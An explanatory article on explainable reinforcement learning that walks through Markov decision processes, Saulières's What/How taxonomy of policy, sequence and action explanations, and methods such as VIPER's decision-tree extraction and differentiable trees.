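# What explainable reinforcement learning explains, how it does so, and why sequences of actions are the least studied

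## What is there to explain in an agent trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards its actions produce, without being shown the right actions. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook, name two distinguishing features: the agent has to find good actions by trial and error, and an action may affect every later reward as well as the next one. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play video games and Go, control robots and fine-tune language models.

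Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of such agents understandable to people. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 works in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that they explain an agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with its surroundings, or a single action. These terms come from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

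### The Markov decision process

The usual formal description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, which Saulières writes as ⟨S, A, R, p⟩. S is the set of states the agent can be in and A the set of actions it can take. The reward function R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. Everything outside the agent counts as the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, so a run looks like this:

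S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

Such a record, or any stretch of it, is a sequence; many papers say "trajectory".

"Markov" means that a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A single photograph of a road does not meet this condition, because it does not show how fast the other cars are moving. When the agent receives only partial or noisy information about the true state, as a robot in a maze does when it sees only the corridor ahead, the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent has to remember some of what it has seen. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as the general case and the fully observed process as a special one.

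In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

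A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In general, it gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a complete policy for the can-collecting robot.

### Return, value and Q-value

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. The total from time t onwards is the return:

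Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count.

Since chance plays a part, the agent can only work with expected returns. The value of a state is the return to expect from that state when the agent follows policy π:

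Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The Q-value is the return to expect from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Some invented figures for the robot show what the Q-value adds. Suppose that a successful search brings in 2 cans and waiting brings in 1, that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue four times out of ten, and that γ is 0.9. Under the policy above, the two state values have to satisfy

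V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(high) + 0.5 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

which gives about 13.8 for the high battery and 12.4 for the low one. The Q-values on a low battery then come to 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.7 for searching. Recharging earns nothing at the next step, and waiting earns a can, yet recharging is the better choice because of what the robot can do afterwards.

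An agent usually does not know the probabilities and has to learn such numbers from experience. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, does it by correcting a running estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the action's value (the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state) minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. After learning, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

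A Q-value is useful for ranking actions but explains the ranking poorly. The figure of 12.4 combines the rewards from every possible future, so it does not show whether recharging ranks first because it brings in more cans or because it avoids rescues.

### Why the policy is hard to read

The robot's policy fits in one sentence. A table with one row per state would still be readable for somewhat larger tasks, but it is impossible for an agent that sees camera images or continuous sensor readings. When the state space is large or continuous, the policy or its Q-values can't be stored exactly, so most methods approximate them with a neural network (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The Deep Q-Network (DQN) algorithm trains a network to output Q-values. Other algorithms train one to output the policy itself, often alongside a value estimate.

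Anyone who has such a network can print out each of its weights, but the amount of arithmetic makes its outputs hard to trace. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, states that a single output can take millions of multiplications and that no human can follow the exact path from input to result.

*STACHE* (2025) notes that total reward does not reveal the logic behind individual actions. An agent can earn a high total reward in the situations its developers tried while relying on a feature that other situations lack.

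### Three questions about one car

Suppose a self-driving car has learned its policy in this way, and a passenger asks, "Why did it do that?"

The passenger may be asking why the car has just braked. This is a question about an action, and much of the answer may lie in the state at that moment, for example a child near the kerb or a wet road.

A passenger might also ask why the car arrived twenty minutes late after it took the ring road, met a queue and stayed in it. This is a question about a sequence, because no single state explains the delay. The passenger wants to know how the turn at the junction, the traffic and the later decision to stay in the queue made the car late, and perhaps what would have happened on the other road.

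A passenger who rides in the car every day may notice that it always hangs back behind lorries and hardly ever overtakes. This driving style is a property of the policy. It shows up across many journeys, and a full account of it would also cover roads the car has not yet driven on.

The boundaries between these questions depend on how the engineers set up the task. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto point out that the actions could be the positions of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tyres, muscle twitches or, at the other extreme, choices of where to drive. If the car sets its pedals ten times a second, a three-second stop is a sequence of thirty actions, whereas taking the ring road is a single action if the car's actions are choices of road. A claim to have explained an action therefore means little unless the reader knows what counts as an action.

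### The vocabulary of explanation

Researchers commonly sort explanations by scope and by when they arise, as *TREX* (2026) summarises. A local explanation covers a specific decision, such as the braking, while a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, such as the driving style. The delayed journey fits neither category well, because it involves more than one decision but much less than the whole policy.

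Explanations also differ in timing. Some agents are "intrinsically" interpretable because their makers restrict the policy from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Other agents are explained "post-hoc", which means that their makers train whatever network performs best and then use a separate method to interpret it. Intrinsic interpretability is a matter of degree, though. Molnar would reserve the term "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, and considers the line between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability blurred.

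Methods also differ in the access they need. A model-specific method works only for a certain kind of model, often because it reads the model's weights or gradients. A model-agnostic method treats the agent as a black box, feeding it states and recording its actions. *STACHE* is a current model-agnostic method for tasks with discrete states. It searches outward from one state to find the connected region in which the agent chooses the same action, and the smallest change to the state that makes the agent choose another. For the car, the search would find how far from the kerb the child could stand before the car no longer braked. People can use the method without access to the agent's network, which matters when a company will not release its agent.

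### Surrogate models and fidelity

A widely used way to explain an opaque policy is to train a simple, readable model to imitate it, called a surrogate model, and read that instead. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as how hard to accelerate. The method runs the trained agent to record the states it visits, queries the agent for its actions in similar states, and fits a decision tree to those actions. Each test in the tree is a linear inequality, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the action. The method then merges neighbouring leaves when one formula works for both.

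In the standard Mountain Car task, a car must build up enough energy to climb out of a valley. Two rules remained at the end for this task. In one region of positions and velocities the car accelerates by 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else by 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is its position and v its velocity. The two rules performed as well as the original network.

Milani and colleagues note that a surrogate gives the reader an approximation of the original policy, not the policy itself. How much this matters for explaining the network depends on the surrogate's fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define as the extent to which it accurately imitates the black box. Researchers compute fidelity like ordinary accuracy, except that they treat the black box's outputs as the correct answers. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the average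 squared difference between the two models' actions. They separately measure performance, or how well the surrogate does the task in the agent's place, by dividing the surrogate's return by the agent's.

A surrogate's fidelity to its agent and its score in the game often do not rise together. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports fidelity scores for surrogates of agents that play Atari games. In MsPacman, a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) reached a fidelity of 82.9% but played noticeably worse than its agent. In RoadRunner, a decision tree with a fidelity of only 54.7% slightly outscored the agent it was imitating. The RoadRunner result suggests that a surrogate can score well without capturing the agent's reasoning, since the tree evidently got its points in some other way.

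Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that a surrogate with a lower error did not always get a higher return. They suspect the cause is drift, in which a small deviation puts the surrogate in a slightly different state, where it deviates again, until it is on a different course. A surrogate that disagrees with its agent on 1% of steps, at random, has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without a disagreement. One disagreement changes little in some tasks, but in others, such as balancing two linked poles on a cart, it can make the whole attempt fail.

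### How a run differs from a classifier's output

This kind of drift arises because an agent's choice helps determine what it sees next. Once the car has turned onto the ring road, it meets only ring-road states, and its policy for the other road no longer affects the journey. An ordinary classifier, such as one that labels photographs, does not drift in this way because mislabelling one photograph does not change which photograph it receives next.

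Many explanations of single actions nevertheless treat the state as an input and the action as its label. These explanations can be accurate, but Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) object in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that they may show which features led the agent to an action without explaining how the action serves its long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. A heat map over the car's camera image might highlight the sign for the ring road, but the passenger still would not know why the car was taking that road.

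Outcomes also come late. A chess-playing agent may receive no reward until the game ends, and then a single −1 for losing after about forty moves. The record of the game doesn't show which move lost it, and the loss may have come from a series of slightly weak moves rather than a single bad one.

Finally, the agent is not the only author of what happens. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a particular sequence, in the form that Murphy gives, is

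p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The π factors come from the agent and the p factors from the environment. The same policy, starting from the same place, can produce a smooth journey on Monday and a twenty-minute delay on Tuesday because a lorry has broken down. Baier and colleagues therefore say the environment may need explaining too, and ask how a system should explain events that its model of the world did not include.

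So the outcome of a run is weak evidence about the choices in it. With the figures above, the can-collecting robot that searches on a low battery comes back with two cans six times out of ten. Those runs look like successes, even though the robot chose an action worth 11.7 when recharging was worth 12.4.

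## How does the What/How taxonomy sort the research?

The passenger's questions about the braking, the late arrival and the driving style concern an action, a sequence and a policy, the three targets in Saulières's taxonomy. Earlier surveys had each used a different scheme, and researchers had not agreed on a standard one. Saulières sorts every work by two questions. The first, "What?", is which target the method tries to make understandable. The second, "How?", is how the method does so. The possible answers to "How?" depend on the target, so the taxonomy is a tree.

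| Target (What) | Way (How) | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Interpretable policy | A readable rule for choosing actions, such as a decision tree, a program or an equation |
| Policy | Policy summary | A selection of sequences or critical states, scores for the features that matter overall, or a comparison of two policies |
| Policy | Human-readable decision process | States, transitions or rewards in terms that people understand |
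| Policy | Visual analysis | Plots and interactive tools for inspecting the agent |
| Sequence | Counterfactual sequence | A comparison with a run in which one or more actions were different |
| Sequence | Important elements | The time steps, states or actions that mattered most to the result |
| Sequence | Human-readable decision process | A run whose actions have a meaning people can follow |
| Action | Feature importance | The parts of the state that led to the action, or a similar state in which the agent would act differently |
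| Action | Expected outcomes | The states, rewards or later actions that should follow from the action |

Most of these ways divide further. Saulières separates interpretable policies into those that are readable from the start and surrogate models, then sorts both groups by form. Feature importance divides into heat maps over images, general-purpose scoring methods and counterfactual states. Expected outcomes divide by what the method predicts.

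In works that use a "human-readable decision process" (Saulières writes "human-readable MDP"), the agent's task is readable, though its policy may stay opaque. For example, a designer can write the reward function as a short series of tests, or group thousands of states under one description in words. This way of explaining appears under two targets. One of the works under sequences is a 2020 system by Li and colleagues for reconstructing magnetic resonance images. Every action is a standard image filter, such as one that blurs or one that picks out edges, so the record of a run is a list of operations that an imaging specialist already knows. The placement is debatable, because the filters are the same in every run and could equally count as a feature of the policy.

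The tree separates intrinsic from post-hoc explanation only at its third level, although many authors treat this distinction as basic. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that follows training, and focuses on interpretability. Saulières covers both and calls both explanation, acknowledging that this is "by abuse of language".

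### How Saulières gathered the works

Saulières gathered papers published up to 2024 by following the citations in 12 earlier surveys and running keyword searches. Ten of the surveys deal with explanations in general, one with interpretable reinforcement learning and one with counterfactual explanations. A paper on sequences that none of the 12 cites could therefore be included only if the keyword searches found it. The cutoff year excludes recent methods such as ORCAID, which would fit among the taxonomy's surrogate models, and STACHE, which would fit among its counterfactual states.

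The selection is otherwise broad, including preprints, a master's thesis, work on several agents that learn together, and works not mainly meant to explain anything. Of the 20 works that represent the reward or the environment's dynamics in a readable form, 11 had another main goal, and Saulières lists them because the result happens to be readable. Saulières does not try to list every work that uses heat maps, because the approach is so popular.

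Other reviewers drew tighter limits. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, searched five databases for studies from about 2017 to mid-2022 and excluded any that were not peer-reviewed, were not in English, focused on multiple agents or produced explainability only as a by-product. Two rounds of screening left 136 studies, and following their citations backwards and forwards added 53 more, for a total of 189. Milani and colleagues required authors to name explainability or interpretability as a goal, included only published work on single agents, and described 49 of 92 candidate papers. The surveys therefore differ in the papers they cover as well as in their schemes.

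### From a paper to a place in the tree

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's policy. The tree could explain either a policy or an action, because the whole tree shows how the agent behaves, and a reader can follow its tests from top to bottom to see why the agent chose an action in a particular state. Saulières classifies such trees under policies because their main result is a readable policy, from which the explanation of an action is derived. Under "How?", VIPER is an interpretable policy and, because it imitates an existing network, also a surrogate model.

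The main result also decides how to classify most other cases. EDGE, by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), learns to predict the agent's final reward in an episode and marks the time steps that contributed most to it. In one example, the user wants to know where the agent went wrong in a game of Pong it lost. The target is that game, so EDGE belongs under sequences, and its way of explaining is "important elements". Someone who ran EDGE on hundreds of games would also learn about the agent's general weaknesses, but would have to derive them from the results for single games.

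HIGHLIGHTS, by Amir and Amir (2018), picks out states in which the choice of action matters a great deal and shows the user a short sequence of play around each. These sequences serve as a sample of how the agent behaves in general, rather than as answers to questions about those particular sequences. Saulières therefore classifies HIGHLIGHTS under policies, as a policy summary made of sequences.

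In a fourth case the target is an action. Yau and colleagues (2020) worked with a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off a passenger. For each move, their method displays the positions the taxi is expected to pass through afterwards, with stronger colours marking higher confidence. This explains the present move by showing where it should lead, so the way is "expected outcomes".

The totals of 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences include some papers more than once, because a paper can have more than one main result. For example, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) combined several techniques, and Saulières lists their paper once under policy summaries and twice under expected outcomes, for the rewards and for the sequence that it shows the user.

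### A sequence as the target and as the means

HIGHLIGHTS and the taxi display use sequences to explain something else, whereas EDGE explains a sequence itself. Sequences therefore appear in three parts of the tree: as targets of explanation, as policy summaries and as expected outcomes. A literature search for methods that show people an agent's trajectories would return work from all three parts, but only work in the first part explains a sequence.

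We can see the difference by swapping the sequence for another. HIGHLIGHTS could replace a stretch of play with another that showed the same habit, and the user would learn the same thing about the agent. EDGE explains a particular game of Pong, so analysing a different game would answer a different question. The passenger who arrived twenty minutes late needs the second kind of explanation, because footage of the car on another day would not explain this delay, even if it showed how the car typically drives.

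The swap is less conclusive for counterfactuals. Alabdulkarim and Riedl (2022) take one or more alternative actions from the user, let the agent's own policy continue from there, and compare the resulting sequence with the original. Saulières classifies this method under sequences. Amitai, Septon and Amir also make the agent take a different action in some state and show what would have followed, but Saulières classifies their method under actions. When the user proposes only one alternative action, the two methods build nearly the same comparison.

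The difference has to come from the user's question. A passenger who asks why the car turned at the junction wants to understand a choice, and the alternative journey is evidence about its consequences. If the passenger asks why the journey took so long, the junction is only part of the answer. The same pair of journeys could serve both purposes, so the classification depends partly on the aim stated in each paper.

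A similar difficulty affects SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. SHAP explains an action when researchers apply it to one state, but when they apply it to every state in one or more episodes and plot the scores, Saulières counts the result as a policy summary. For example, Wang and colleagues (2020) plotted how the importance of each feature changed over an episode of machine control. If an engineer used that plot to find out what had happened in that episode, the target of the explanation would be a sequence.

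The taxonomy is still usable despite these cases. The main result is clear in most works, and readers can use the two questions to find similar methods quickly. But the boundary of the "sequence" category is less clear than the one between a policy and an action, which matters because so few works are in that category.

### Other ways to divide the field

Reviewers before Saulières sorted much of the same literature differently. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used two distinctions from explainable AI in general, scope (local or global) and timing (intrinsic or post-hoc). Milani and colleagues sorted by the part of the learning agent that an explanation concerns. Their "feature importance" category covers the immediate context of single actions, "learning process and MDP" covers the past experiences or the components of the decision process that led to the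 current behaviour, and "policy-level" covers long-term behaviour. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted by four components, which are the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

The placement of individual papers shows how far these schemes diverge. EDGE is one useful case. Five others are:

- linear model U-trees, by Liu and colleagues (2018), which approximate an agent's Q-values with a readable tree
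- the system of Hayes and Shah (2017), which answers questions about a robot's controller in words
- reward decomposition as Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) developed it, which compares actions by the named parts of the reward they favour
- the causal model of Madumal and colleagues (2020), which links actions to their effects on features of the state
- the "interestingness elements" of Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), which are notable moments from an agent's history.

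| Work | Saulières | Puiutta and Veith | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model U-trees | Policy: interpretable policy | Global and local, post-hoc | Feature importance | Agent model, and also state |
| Hayes and Shah | Policy: human-readable decision process | Global, post-hoc | Feature importance | Agent model |
| Reward decomposition | Action: expected outcomes | Global, post-hoc | Learning process and MDP | Reward |
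| Causal model | Action: expected outcomes | Local, post-hoc | Learning process and MDP | Agent model |
| Interestingness elements | Policy: policy summary | Local, post-hoc | – | State |
| EDGE | Sequence: important elements | – | Learning process and MDP | State |

A dash means that the survey does not list the work. EDGE appeared after Puiutta and Veith had finished theirs.

Reward decomposition has a different label in every column, and each is defensible. One label reflects that the user compares two actions. Another is global, because the division into parts holds for every state the agent might meet. A third reflects that the parts belong to the reward function, which is part of the decision process. The disagreement over interestingness elements is more serious, since Puiutta and Veith call them local and Saulières treats them as a summary of the whole policy. Both descriptions have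 some basis, because the method picks out particular moments and uses them to show what the agent can and cannot do.

**Scope and timing.** Puiutta and Veith's scheme helps someone who already has a trained agent see which methods will still work on it. Its weakness is that some explanations, such as that of the delayed journey, fall between its local and global categories. Puiutta and Veith define a local explanation as one for "an instance/for a group of instances". The steps of a run form a group, but the definition leaves out their order and the fact that each step leads to the next. Their table lists three methods as both global and local. One of them, by van der Waa and colleagues (2018), contrasts the consequences of the agent's policy with those of a policy derived from the user's question, and Saulières uses it as the standard example of a counterfactual sequence. This method also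 falls between the two categories, so its double listing is understandable.

Milani and colleagues have a subcategory for methods that identify the training experiences that most influenced what an agent learned. Dao and colleagues (2018), for instance, recorded the states that most influenced the learned policy's decisions. Saulières's What/How tree has no target for the learning process and files this work among the policy summaries, which obscures how an agent came to behave as it does.

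The Milani scheme has no category for sequences. They appear at the policy level, where influential trajectories make up a summary of the agent's behaviour, so they are a means of explanation rather than what is explained. EDGE does explain a sequence, but the scheme places it among methods for decomposing the reward.

Milani and colleagues called policy-level explanation "less-studied", while Saulières finds that policies have received the most attention. The additional papers explain part of this difference, but a good deal of it comes from how the two schemes classify readable policies. Milani and colleagues put them under feature importance because a decision tree shows which features determine each action. Their table of representative works has 24 entries under feature importance and 9 at the policy level. Nine of the 24 are methods for learning a readable policy or converting an opaque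 policy into one, and Saulières files all nine under policies. Moving them would leave 15 entries under feature importance and raise the policy level to 18.

**Components of the task.** Qing and colleagues objected to overlap in the categories of Milani and colleagues, who class policies written as programs under feature importance, for example, although such policies also explain long-term goals. To avoid this, Qing and colleagues assign each method to one category by its main objective. Some overlap remains, since linear model U-trees appear in their tables both for explaining the agent's model and for explaining the state. The trees do both, because they approximate the Q-values and also rank the features.

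Qing and colleagues' scheme covers time in more detail than the two before it. Its state category sorts methods by whether they examine past states, the current observation or predicted future states. Its task category covers agents in which a high-level controller chooses subtasks and low-level controllers carry them out, so a single explanation can cover many steps of behaviour. Saulières places these hierarchical agents under interpretable policies, which makes it harder to see that their explanations can span many steps.

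Qing and colleagues also have a subcategory called "historical trajectory", which they define by the influence of past states on the agent's decision making, so it covers explanations of decisions rather than of sequences. EDGE is in this group even though it explains the final reward of an episode. A passenger's question about a late arrival would also have to go there, because no other category fits better.

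Dazeley and colleagues start from the causes of behaviour. According to Qing and colleagues, the full framework includes the agent's goals, expectations and dispositions as well as perceptions, actions and events. Dazeley and colleagues sorted existing methods using a simplified version with two categories. According to Saulières, one covers how the agent's perception affects its actions and outcomes, and the other covers how the choice of action affects the outcome. Comparing the two versions shows which causes researchers have mostly left alone. Neither category separates the outcome of one action from the outcome of a long series of actions.

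**Explanation methods and users' questions.** Bekkemoen divides studies into interpretable agents, intrinsic explainability and post-hoc explainability, and then by whether a method conveys its explanation through generation, representation or inspection. These categories expand on "How?" but don't cover "What?". Bekkemoen partly fills this gap by linking methods to questions that people working with an agent might ask, such as "how can I get the agent to do _?" That question is about changing behaviour, which has no obvious branch in the What/How tree.

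Baier and colleagues, who considered planning and robotics together with reinforcement learning, list three objects of explanation: the decision sequence, the decision-making algorithm and the environment. Saulières's What/How taxonomy has no target for the algorithm, and it includes the environment only as a way of explaining policies and sequences. Questions about how an agent explores during training, or why its model of the world differs from the real one, are easier to find in Baier and colleagues' scheme. They regard their list as a beginning and call for a unified taxonomy covering all the fields concerned with sequential decisions.

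But their category for decision sequences is very wide. It includes the actions, the states, the outcomes, the agent's objectives and comparisons with other sequences, along with everything that influenced them. For reinforcement learning, they mention both local decisions and whole policies as things to explain in this category. VIPER, HIGHLIGHTS, EDGE and the taxi display would all belong there, so the category would look well studied even if nobody had tried to explain why one particular journey ended late.

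## How is a whole policy explained?

The passenger who asks why the car always hangs back behind lorries is asking about its policy. The most direct answer is a policy that people can read, and researchers have worked on this approach more than any other. Saulières counts 88 such works, and the most common form is the decision tree. VIPER is a useful first example because the VIPER paper reports both what its trees achieved and where one of them failed.

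### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

VIPER needs a trained neural network to imitate, along with the network's Q-values. The simplest way to imitate a network is to run it, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a decision tree to the record. But the tree's errors can lead it to states that the network never visits, for which it has no training data.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this by running the tree itself and looking up what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. They took this idea from DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm. VIPER works as follows:

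1. Run the network for several games and record its action in every state.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, picking a state more often if a mistake there would cost more.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the new tree, record the states it reaches and the action the network would take in each, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then keep the tree that does best in testing.

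Step 2 is VIPER's own contribution. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the network's values, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst possible action. The earlier figures for the can-collecting robot give a weight of about 0.7 on a low battery, where the robot can recharge for 12.4 or search for 11.7. On a high battery, searching is worth 13.8 and waiting 13.4, so the weight is about 0.4. VIPER would therefore train on a low-battery record about twice as often as on a high-battery one.

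Bastani and colleagues show why the weights matter with a task that resembles a corridor. The largest reward is through a door near the left end, and a very slightly smaller one is at the right end. The best policy walks left and turns at the door. A policy that always walks left differs from it only at the door, but earns nothing. Counting disagreements would still rank that policy above one that always walks right, which disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Adding up the reward lost through the disagreements reverses this ranking.

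They also prove a bound for the general method behind VIPER. If J is the expected cost of a policy (the return with its sign reversed), T the number of steps and ε the average weighted training error, then with enough training some imitator π̂ of the network π* satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε + a small term

The older bound for DAGGER multiplies Tε by the most reward that a single mistake can lose. In a balancing task that factor can be as large as T, because one mistake can drop the pole and lose all the remaining reward. The new bound avoids this factor as long as the imitator is accurate in the critical states. However, the proof requires the training problem to be convex, which it is not for decision trees, so the evidence for trees is experimental.

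| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The last small gain in performance can require a much larger tree. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 31 nodes to draw level with the built-in opponent, 127 to win by 20 points and 769 to win by the maximum of 21. DAGGER needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same three results. VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

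### What the checks on Pong and cart-pole established

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides the states into regions using simple inequalities, which standard software can analyze.

For Atari Pong, they checked robustness, which is how far the numbers describing a state can shift before the tree's action changes. The check took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. They ran a comparable check on a neural network using a leading tool for such checks. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Robustness is a limited guarantee, though, because a policy can consistently choose the wrong action.

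In the toy version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent and the rules of motion are fully known, which allowed a stronger check of whether the tree ever loses. It is enough to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, because the same argument then applies to the next bounce. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked.

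For cart-pole, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten time steps and under a linear approximation of the physics. A separate check tested for stability, which requires the cart and pole to settle at the goal. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. Both had still earned a perfect reward because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to train one to imitate a controller from classical control theory, and they verified its stability for starting points very close to the goal.

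### When the tree and the network differ

The main objection to surrogate models is that a surrogate may differ from the agent where it matters, as the toy Pong failure illustrates. The tree and the network both scored a perfect 250 in testing, yet the network did not fail where the tree did. Anyone reading the tree to learn about the network would have found a flaw that the network doesn't have. The network could also have flaws that the tree lacks, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network has other counterexamples.

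Their answer is to use the tree in place of the network. How closely the tree matches the network then no longer matters, because people can read and check the policy that actually acts. This works well when the tree performs well enough, and on half-cheetah it lost only about 4% of the reward. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. And if a company keeps running the network, a proof about the tree may not hold for the product.

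The 769-node tree is also too large to be much use to a person as a description of how the agent plays in general, since its 384 tests lead to 385 separate cases, one for each leaf. Its explanation of a particular action is manageable, because Bastani and colleagues limited the depth of their Pong trees to 16, so a reader needs to follow at most 16 tests to see why the tree chose that action.

Software can verify a tree that is too large for a person to understand, but this doesn't explain the policy to people. Researchers have also tried to make the trees smaller. Some let each test use a weighted sum of several features. Saulières describes one such method, by Dai and colleagues (2022), whose trees need only 1.1% as many parameters as the network they imitate. However, these tests are harder to read than tests of a single feature, which offsets part of the benefit of a smaller tree. Sieusahai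 and Guzdial (2021) instead changed the input, so that their trees test the positions of characters and objects in a game rather than raw pixels. A test such as "is the ghost to the left of the player?" is easier for a reader to interpret than a test of one pixel's brightness.

The number of nodes in a tree is only an indirect measure of whether people understand it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes an earlier tree method for this reason, since its developers called it more interpretable without testing it on anyone.

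### Policies that are readable from the start

An agent can also learn a readable policy directly, which avoids any mismatch with another network, but such a policy is difficult to train. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result. This does not work for an ordinary decision tree, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the tree's actions unchanged and occasionally changes one abruptly.

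Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, soften each yes-or-no test into a number between 0 and 1:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of state features, β their weights, φ the threshold and α the steepness of the change from no to yes. The tree's output blends both branches in proportion to μ, so every parameter has a gradient. After training, Silva and colleagues convert the result into an ordinary tree by keeping only the most heavily weighted feature at each node and the most probable action at each leaf.

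They also examined which learning algorithm suits such trees. In a small task with four states, Q-learning could stop at five different threshold values, only one of which was correct. Policy gradient, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, could stop only at 2.465, where the ideal threshold was 2.5. They therefore recommend policy gradient.

The softened trees matched or beat a neural network in every task Silva and colleagues tried. The final, readable trees earned up to seven times the average reward of trees trained the older way, on a fixed batch of data. In a user study by the same group, people found trees and lists of rules more helpful than a neural network as a decision aid and worked more efficiently with them. A neural network is easy to beat in such a comparison, but the study at least tested readability on people.

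The conversion at the end is a weak point because it leaves people reading a slightly different tree from the one that was trained. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026) note in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* that trees generally lose quality when each node keeps only one of its features. They use a later variant by Paleja and colleagues (2022), which optimises the hard yes-or-no tree throughout training.

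A policy can be a set of rules, an equation or a program instead of a tree. Some agents learn fuzzy rules, in which a state can partly satisfy a condition, or rules in formal logic that list an action's preconditions. Others learn a short equation that computes the action from the state. Saulières also describes three methods that directly learn programs, which can contain loops as well as conditions. One of these methods, by Trivedi and colleagues (2021), first learns a continuous map of possible programs and then searches it for one that solves the task.

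Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) also produce readable programs, but they search for a program that imitates a trained network, so Saulières classes these programs as surrogates. The network makes the search practical by narrowing the range of programs to consider. According to Bastani and colleagues, however, neural networks outperform these programs even on cart-pole.

### Trees that show a plan

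An ordinary decision tree gives one action for the current state. A passenger in a self-driving car might learn that the car is about to move left, but not whether it is overtaking or leaving the road. Hirota and colleagues address this with trees that output the next ten actions.

In the first of two designs, called temporal ensemble, the agent takes a weighted average of the actions that its last ten plans contain for the present moment. The plans then influence what the agent does, but old plans can hinder it when conditions change suddenly. In the second, called temporal prediction, the agent executes only the first action of each new plan and displays the rest as a forecast. Training rewards forecasts that match what the agent later does.

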